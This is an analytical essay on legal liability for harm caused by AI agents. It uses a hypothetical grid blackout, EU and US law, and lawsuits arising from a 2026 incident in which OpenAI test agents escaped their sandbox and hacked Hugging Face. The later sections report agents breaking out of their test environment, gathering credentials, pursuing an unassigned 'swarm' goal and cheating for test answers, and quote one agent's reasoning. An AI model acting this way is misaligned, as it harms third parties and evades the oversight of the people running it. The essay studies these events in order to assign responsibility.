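Suppose fifty grid companies use the same model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of a blackout that does $4 billion of harm. Extra testing that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance. The testing would prevent an average of $2 million of harm a year at each company, too little for any one of them to buy it alone, but $100 million across all fifty. The companies could in theory share the cost, but the developer can simply run the tests, and it has a strong financial reason to do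 so if it expects to pay for blackouts.

The developer may also be the only party with enough money to pay damages. At $10 million per death, 400 deaths would cost $4 billion, which could bankrupt a regional grid company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI puts the company's valuation above $850 billion, although a valuation is not cash and might collapse after a disaster. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility. She adds that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

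On the other hand, the developer did not connect the agent to the switches, and it may not know that the grid company is a customer. It also cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Liability could also make developers too cautious. Customers keep most of the benefit of a useful model, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm might refuse to serve hospitals or power companies, even where its agent would prevent more deaths than it caused.

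The worry about withholding useful products is reasonable, but a developer could instead charge dangerous businesses more or require a manual lock on the switches as a condition of sale. The argument about foresight is weaker, because a developer can know that some customers will give agents dangerous powers without predicting every task, especially if its advertising encourages them to do so. Florida's complaint describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm, price products and diagnose mechanical problems. The developer's distance from the control room is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for every mistake its customers make, but it doesn't excuse the developer's own carelessness.

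### Negligence in building and releasing a model

A developer can be careless in testing a model, deciding to release it, monitoring it afterwards or building safeguards. In version B of the blackout, the families might ask whether the developer tested what the agent would do when saving money conflicted with keeping people safe, whether managers released the model despite a bad result, and whether anyone followed up when another customer's agent shut down a factory. In version A, they would ask why the model obeyed an order to cut off power to a region during a heat wave.

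They would then have to show what a reasonable developer would have done. Courts often start with what other companies in the industry do, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, and their methods change every few months. A court can also find a company negligent even if it followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

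A company's own documents can be better evidence than industry practice of what care required. Florida alleges that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists had urged, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pushed out one version of ChatGPT without enough safety review. If Florida could prove this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody knew what precautions were needed.

The families would also have to prove that better testing would have prevented the blackout, which is difficult when the failure is rare. If an agent does something disastrous once in every thousand runs, a hundred test runs will miss it about nine times in ten, and it takes three thousand to catch it about 95 per cent of the time. A developer that ran a hundred could say that a few hundred more would probably have found nothing either. The court would have to decide how many runs were reasonable for a model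 that might control a power supply. These figures hold only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

### When is a model defective?

Product liability avoids some of these problems because a claim depends on the product instead of the company's conduct. Copies of a model are normally identical, so a claim would usually concern the model's design rather than a manufacturing defect, such as a badly made brake in one car. Florida's complaint relies on three tests for a defective design.

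Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Few people would expect an agent to black out a region when told to lower costs, so this test favours the families. But ordinary people have no settled expectations about much of what an AI agent does, and those who have read about agents misbehaving may expect very little safety from them.

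The risk-benefit test compares a design's dangers with its usefulness. Florida argues that ChatGPT fails this test partly because OpenAI has warned that AI could cause human extinction. That warning might help prove that the company knew of serious risks, but a court should compare the risks and benefits of the particular design that caused the harm. Likewise, the benefits of AI in general would be irrelevant to whether a grid agent needs to be able to disconnect customers without asking.

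The last test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Florida suggests designing ChatGPT without its harmful features, listening to the company's scientists and keeping its safety teams. Only the first is a design, and it is vague. The families in the blackout could be more specific by proposing a model trained to stop and ask before any action that could endanger life.

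Experts might be able to test a proposed safer design by giving the original model and a modified one the same instructions and simulated controls, then running each thousands of times. If the original caused a blackout in 12 runs out of 10,000 and the modified model in none, that would be strong evidence of a better design. The developer could reply that the modified model also refused hundreds of ordinary tasks. Much of this evidence would also be useful in a negligence claim, so American strict liability for defective design is often closer to negligence than the term suggests.

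American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against Character Technologies to proceed, but only over the app's design, not the ideas its chatbot expressed. An agent that operates switches fits product liability law more easily than a chatbot does, because the harm comes from the agent's actions rather than from text someone reads.

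### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats AI systems as products whether customers download them or use them over the internet. Developers count as manufacturers and must pay for harm that a defect causes, even if they were not at fault. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

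Only human beings can claim under the new rules. They can recover losses from death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, including funeral costs and lost income. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they used it only for work, and for lost data they did not use professionally. National law decides whether relatives can claim and whether anyone receives money for pain and suffering. The rules exclude purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if the agent loses the customer's money.

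The families in the blackout could therefore claim from the developer even though they were never its customers. A factory that lost ten days of production could not claim, and neither could the grid company. A blackout that cost businesses a billion dollars but hurt nobody would be mostly outside the directive. For mass deaths, the new rules are more generous to claimants than the old ones. The 1985 directive let each country cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect, at €70 million or more, and the new directive does not.

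A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for some foreseeable misuse. Weak cybersecurity can also be a defect, which could help the families in version C if the model was unusually easy to fool with planted instructions. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. Matthias treated unpredictability as a reason why the maker might not be responsible, while European legislators concluded nearly the opposite, but only about who must pay compensation.

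The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* summarises how the new rules lighten the burden of proof, which still falls on the injured person. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

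This would help the families a great deal. They could argue that blacking out a region to save money is an obvious malfunction, and leave the developer to prove otherwise, without having to explain what happened inside the neural network. The grid company's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owed them, since a manufacturer's liability to victims stays the same when a third party also contributed to the harm.

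The developer's best defence might be one that the directive keeps from the old law. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence conflicts somewhat with the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour. A court could reconcile the two by asking how the developer describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have found one obscure aim hidden in the weights, but if the defect was the model's ability to take drastic action without permission, the industry has known about that problem for years. Individual countries can also restrict the defence.

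The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

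The AI Act is a poor substitute, because it gives victims no general right to compensation. There is also a gap in liability before a product reaches the market. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. If an agent escaped from a developer's laboratory and damaged a stranger's property, the developer could argue that it had not yet placed any product on the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new law to cover testing and development, partly for this reason.

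### When the weights are public

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Since they can no longer monitor or correct the copies, their main chances to be careful come before release.

A court could excuse the developer from monitoring that is no longer possible, or it could expect more care before release because the developer chose to give up that ability. The second approach is more convincing, because a company that can switch off a faulty model within an hour can reasonably accept more uncertainty at release than one that can never withdraw it. Careful testing would then cover what the model can do without its safeguards, since some people will certainly remove them.

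If the grid company retrained the downloaded model on ten years of its own records and the agent then caused the blackout, the original developer could blame the retraining. The *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, would make a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer made a "material and substantial change" to the product, or if it intentionally misused the product contrary to an express warranty and the misuse caused the harm. Connecting an unmodified model to a set of switches would probably not count as changing it, although it may be more dangerous than retraining.

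The European directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so a student who publishes a small open-source model as a hobby is not liable under it. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in the software and the original author is not.

The position of a large company that gives away a model's weights is less clear. The directive covers products that companies supply free of charge in the course of business, including as part of a sponsoring campaign. If a company released a free model to attract customers to its paid cloud service, a court might well call that commercial. The preamble describes free and open-source software as software with openly shared source code that people may freely use, modify and redistribute. A model with public weights but a restrictive licence might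 not meet that description.

### A shield for catastrophes in Illinois

Another Illinois bill would have protected developers from liability for the largest disasters. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it. The protection would have applied to "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human did it.

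A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on its test results. The bill covers models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training or cost more than $100 million in computing. A developer would not have to publish either document if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or by giving an American federal agency access to its models for testing.

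In version B of the blackout, 400 people died and the agent chose the method by itself, so the developer would probably be protected even if it had been negligent. In version A, the employee ordered the blackout, which a court might consider meaningful human intervention. The developer could then have less protection from lawsuits in version A, even though somebody else was more obviously to blame.

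Liability normally grows with the harm, but the threshold could eliminate it once there are enough victims. If the blackout killed or seriously injured 99 people, their families could sue the developer for ordinary negligence. A 100th victim could end all of their claims, cutting the developer's liability from hundreds of millions of dollars to nothing.

Excluding negligence would also give developers less reason to look for problems. A developer that never ran an important test could say it was unaware of the risk, and might be better protected than one that ran the test and ignored the result. The published protocol is supposed to prevent this, but it only has to summarize the company's testing at a high level, and the bill sets no minimum standard for the tests. The developer also has to follow the protocol only before release, so it would keep its protection if it promised to watch for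 incidents afterwards and carelessly failed to.

OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while still allowing people and businesses to use the technology. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, also warned against a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules, according to PPC Land (2026). Avoiding inconsistency is a reasonable argument for common safety requirements, and the bill would have given way to overlapping federal rules, but it is a weaker argument for removing negligence. Companies already face negligence claims in every state, so an exemption in Illinois would have made state rules less consistent.

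*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior said that the bill set a very low standard, because the law usually disregards a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that developers would get nearly complete protection for meeting a very weak requirement. The policy director of Secure AI, a campaign group, said that 90 per cent of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as he described it did not mention the bill's conditions, so the poll is weak evidence of what voters would think of the actual proposal.

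Anthropic supported a rival bill, Senate Bill 3261. It would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Developers would be liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill would not create a special right to compensation after a catastrophe, but people would keep their ordinary rights to it.

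SB 3444 has not become law. Cunningham himself said in April that the final version was very unlikely to give developers sweeping relief. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the last action in mid-July.

Illinois instead enacted Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026), but victims cannot sue under the act (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier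 AI transparency and audit requirements*). A $3 million fine is tiny compared with $4 billion of harm, so the families might benefit most from the audits, which could show what the developer had promised and whether it kept those promises.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. He called it the first lawsuit of its kind by a state, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Most of the complaint concerns consumer protection and children, but it also blames ChatGPT for helping people plan violence. It alleges that before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six, the gunman asked ChatGPT how many victims would make him notorious and when the student union was busiest. It also alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate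 his handgun minutes before the attack. The complaint also mentions a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose perpetrator had long conversations with ChatGPT.

Florida's attorney general alleges negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, among other things. The state is seeking damages, court orders against the company and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful breach of Florida's consumer protection law. A victim's widow has filed her own lawsuit.

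In these shootings, a person intended the deaths and caused them directly. OpenAI could argue that the gunman's decision was an intervening cause, and that he would have found the same information elsewhere because it is easy to learn when a student union is busy or how a common handgun works. Florida could reply, as the families would in version C, that safeguards exist to stop such people. Florida's case is stronger if ChatGPT volunteered advice or encouraged the plan than if it answered a series of ordinary questions.

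Both sides of this argument change when the agent carries out the harm itself. The developer in version B could not blame a murderer, because nobody intended the deaths. The families could also easily show that the model's output made a difference, since the agent cut the power. But Florida can point to conversations that, it says, showed the danger before anyone was hurt. A request to lower an electricity company's costs contains no such warning, so the families would have to identify a mistake by the developer other than its response to a suspicious user.

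### How far will courts go?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is harder while standards of reasonable care are still developing. Calo nevertheless thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

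Lior is more optimistic about what victims can prove. She says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. In her view, courts do not always need to understand how an AI system works before holding somebody liable for it.

Much of what Calo and Lior say is compatible. A court could require negligence, as Calo expects, and then infer it from the circumstances, as Lior suggests. They were not debating each other, but they seem further apart on how the law should classify the most advanced AI. Lior, in criticizing SB 3444, compares such AI with highly dangerous activities, while Calo expects its usefulness to count against strict liability. Calo's prediction seems more likely for AI models in general, since judges would hesitate to put a program that drafts letters in the same class as explosives. They might treat a model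 built to control power stations differently.

Lior's example also works better for some accidents than for others. A car clearly must stop at a red light, and blacking out a region during a heat wave is almost as clearly wrong, but many other decisions by an agent are harder to judge. Even an obvious failure may not show who was at fault. Courts traditionally infer negligence from an accident when the defendant controlled whatever caused it, but here control was divided between the developer, which trained the model, and the grid company, which controlled its access to the switches.

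In version B, the inference would probably apply to the grid company first. To extend it to the developer, the families would need further evidence, such as a test in which an earlier version of the model had ignored safety to save money. A similar blackout at a second company would also be strong evidence, particularly if that company had different managers and equipment but used the same model.

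## When the agent pursues a goal nobody gave it

In version D of the blackout, the agent cut the power to pursue a goal nobody had given it. The closest real case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test. Nobody had ordered the intrusion. OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, because it had trained the models, put them to work and set their tasks.

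### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, in an environment designed to keep them off the open internet, but the agents got out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

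Much of this cheating did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but some had read public documents suggesting that the grader would also check how they found it, so they carried on. OpenAI's own grader did not check this.

The incident falls between versions B and D. OpenAI wanted the agents to pass the test, and breaking into another company was an unwanted method, as in version B. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering passwords and access for the group. One wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Nobody had given them that goal, so this part of the incident is more like version D.

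Experts soon disagreed about whether to blame the technology. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, says that switching off safeguards was a human decision and that the AI followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, says that the AI "did this hack all by itself". A human decision did make the break-in possible, as Cools says, but the instructions did not mention Hugging Face, and Shea-Blymyer is right that no person chose the target. OpenAI's responsibility depends largely on what its staff knew beforehand.

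### Who knew what, and when

Two employees had warned OpenAI's top executives months earlier, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The account of the other events below relies mainly on OpenAI's own investigation and takes some dates from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

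| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests | Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly, and the employees say no new precautions followed |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
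| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal system | The security team repaired and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
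| 19 to 21 July | Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, then told Hugging Face and the public |

Nothing public shows that any one person at OpenAI had all of this information. The company concedes that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response, but says this is clear in hindsight. That excuse is weaker for the decision on 27 June, when staff let the test continue after tracing suspicious activity to the agents. It is also weak for the decision to restart the tests in July without finding out what the team had seen in May.

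The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says instead that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

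### Why hacking law fits badly

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that legislators wrote the requirements of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, with human offenders in mind. No court has decided how to assess intention when an AI system carries out the break-in. For one of the basic offences, a prosecutor must show that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack software inside the test, but there is no public evidence that they intended an attack on Hugging Face or knew about it while it was happening.

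Cohen and colleagues suggest relying on a provision about a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards disabled and some connection to the outside world. However, recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage, and a prosecutor would still struggle to prove that the access was intentional.

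The precedents they cite have the same limitation. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that copied itself across the early internet and disrupted computers at universities and military sites. He had not meant to cause damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. In a 2021 case, a court let a claim proceed over damage from a software update that Porsche had deliberately sent to customers' cars. These cases would help a prosecutor if OpenAI had sent its agents into Hugging Face and they had done more damage than it expected. They are less useful against a company whose agents went somewhere it had not sent them.

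The Act works better when an agent does what its maker wants. In March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity could hardly deny that it intended the access, because logging in was part of the service. By June the case was before an appeals court.

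A prosecutor might try to attribute the agents' state of mind to OpenAI. American courts already attribute an employee's intentions to a company if the employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The agents also left written evidence that would be very damaging if it came from a person. During the attack on Hugging Face, one wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", and then, "Yet goal solution." But an AI agent is not an employee, and a court would be going much further if it inferred a company's criminal intent from a model's recorded reasoning.

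In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Act against people who use AI to break into computers. The executive order may lead to more prosecutions, but it cannot change what a prosecutor has to prove.

### Careless or reckless?

A negligence claim would not require anyone at OpenAI to have intended the access. The claimant could argue that a reasonable company would have stopped testing hacking models after seeing agents reach the internet in May and move through its network in June, at least until it understood how they had done it. Pausing a test delays the work, but it is a simple precaution. OpenAI has since introduced more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. American courts generally do not let claimants use later repairs like these to prove earlier carelessness, though they may use them to show that a precaution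 was feasible if the defendant denies it.

Recklessness would be harder to prove because it requires awareness of the risk. The staff on call in June may have known that agents were misbehaving but not realised that the agents could attack another company. An executive may have read a general warning about monitoring without hearing about either incident.

American courts have sometimes added together what different employees knew to decide what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. Other courts have been wary of using this method to prove a guilty state of mind. One employee might know that agents can reach the internet, and another that they are good at hacking, without anybody having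 decided to risk an attack on Hugging Face. In a negligence case, however, the company's failure to bring those facts together could itself be the mistake.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It could also support the charge, because a document that lists escape as a risk proves the company knew about it. The record would protect a company only if its precautions were adequate for the risks it had written down.

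The case for negligence looks strong on the public evidence. Whether anyone was reckless depends on what particular people understood in late June and early July, which outsiders do not know.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST alleges that the company broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

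The words about causing access fit an AI agent because the company does not have to do the accessing itself. But the company must act knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. It also claims that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

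Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a strong suspicion, so carelessness is not enough. The events of May and June suggest that some OpenAI staff knew agents could get online. LASST would still have to show that somebody thought the agents were highly likely to break into other people's computers and chose not to find out.

LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants challenge a business practice that breaks another law if they lost money or property because of it. LASST does not own the computers the agents attacked, but it says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the claim is not far-fetched. OpenAI could still reply that LASST chose to get involved.

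LASST wants a court order restricting OpenAI's conduct. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. Part of the proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation or causing such access. That part would do little, because OpenAI could obey it and still lose control of its agents. LASST also asks the court to forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which could cover how OpenAI runs its tests. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

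### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

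Bonta's legal claims largely avoid the problem of intent. He accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is broadly a condition that harms or endangers many people. To argue that the company's testing endangers the public, he doesn't need to prove that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face. But traditional examples of a public nuisance include blocked roads and polluted rivers, and courts disagree about extending the concept to modern industries. A California appeals court accepted a public nuisance claim over lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over opioids in 2021.

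Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000 for each defendant. It could be far larger if the court counted each customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. Changes to the company's testing would probably matter more than the penalties.

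OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published. The first point may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also undercuts any claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

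### What AB 316 changes

LASST relies on a California statute, AB 316, to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. The statute took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed them. The defendant may not argue as a defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

In California civil cases, this largely rules out treating an AI agent's decision as an intervening cause. If the families in version D sued there, the developer could not argue that the agent's own choice relieved it of liability for careless testing. The grid company also could not use that argument to excuse the access it gave the agent.

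The families would still have to prove every element of negligence. AB 316 also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. So the developer could not argue that the agent was to blame instead of the company, but it could argue that it had tested the model thoroughly and had no reason to expect such behaviour. Many defendants will probably make the second argument about the same events.

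AB 316 therefore does not create strict liability or remove the need to prove a required state of mind. LASST may be able to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it still has to prove that someone at the company acted knowingly. The statute concerns civil claims, so it would not help a prosecutor.

### Does each incident make the next more foreseeable?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, reached a similar position in July 2026 by interpreting existing English law. In a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it calls liability for autonomous acts "highly likely" unless the acts were unforeseeable. The taskforce says much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have done. Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the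 real world* discusses the statement alongside the Hugging Face break-in and concludes that courts are unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as an answer.

Whether the exception for unforeseeable acts applies depends on how broadly a court describes the act. Probably nobody foresaw that agents would break into Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grader did not make. But many people could have foreseen that a model skilled at hacking might attack something outside its test. The taskforce's phrase "acts of the kind in question" supports the broader description, as does the usual rule that only the type of harm must be foreseeable.

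Under the taskforce's approach, a court can also reduce damages, but not eliminate them, if the victim was partly at fault. OpenAI might point out that its agents used login details that some Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet. But the agents also used previously unknown weaknesses, and Hugging Face may not be at fault for its users' carelessness.

The Hugging Face incident led other companies to look for similar cases. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic reviewed its test records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Meta disclosed a similar intrusion, and the Indian Express reported a case involving Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

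These disclosures make later incidents more foreseeable and can change what reasonable care requires. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a manual lock on the grid company's switches costs $1 million a year and would prevent a blackout that does $4 billion of harm. If the company reasonably puts the risk at one in 10,000 a year, the expected harm is $400,000 and the lock looks too expensive. If incidents elsewhere show that one in 1,000 is more realistic, the expected harm is $4 million and leaving out the lock is careless.

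A break-in during a hacking test is weak evidence that an invoice-sorting agent will do something dangerous. It is stronger evidence about an agent in a control room, because it shows that agents can get past software barriers and keep following a plan that no longer serves any purpose.

Publishing an incident also creates evidence for future claimants. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and a lawyer will surely quote those words if something similar happens again. Keeping quiet may not protect a company, because if a court later ordered it to hand over its records, a secret incident would be good evidence that it knew of the danger and was therefore possibly reckless.

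### Could the agent itself be responsible?

A legal system can treat AI agents as persons whether or not they are conscious. In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties, and legislators have given that status to companies and, in New Zealand, to the Whanganui River. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it. The taskforce confirmed in its statement that AI systems have no legal personality in England.

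Making the agent a legal person would not by itself compensate the families. Suppose legislators did so and required the grid company to give its agent a $50 million fund, or $125,000 for each of the 400 families. If the agent's liability replaced the company's, the company would pay $50 million instead of facing a $4 billion claim. If the company remained liable as well, the families could simply sue the company. The fund would help them most when no company was liable, but legislators could require insurance for such cases without making the agent a person.

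A court would also have to decide which entity counts as the person. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, most of them apparently running on the same internal model. If each run of the model is a separate person, the runs responsible had ended before any trial could begin. If the person is the model's weights, a penalty would affect every agent that uses them, including those that did nothing wrong. OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights after the incident as a safety measure. This somewhat resembles imprisonment, but a developer does not need to find a model guilty before taking it out of use.

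Punishment differs from such measures because it expresses blame. Sparrow doubted that a machine could suffer as punishment requires, and Krook adds that an AI agent has no guilty mind as the law currently defines one. He illustrates this with the chatbot that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail. Under the English Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Giannetto* (1997), a husband could become an accomplice just by replying "oh goody" when he hears that someone plans to kill his wife. A human friend who told Chail that his plan was wise would therefore probably have been guilty, but the chatbot could not be.

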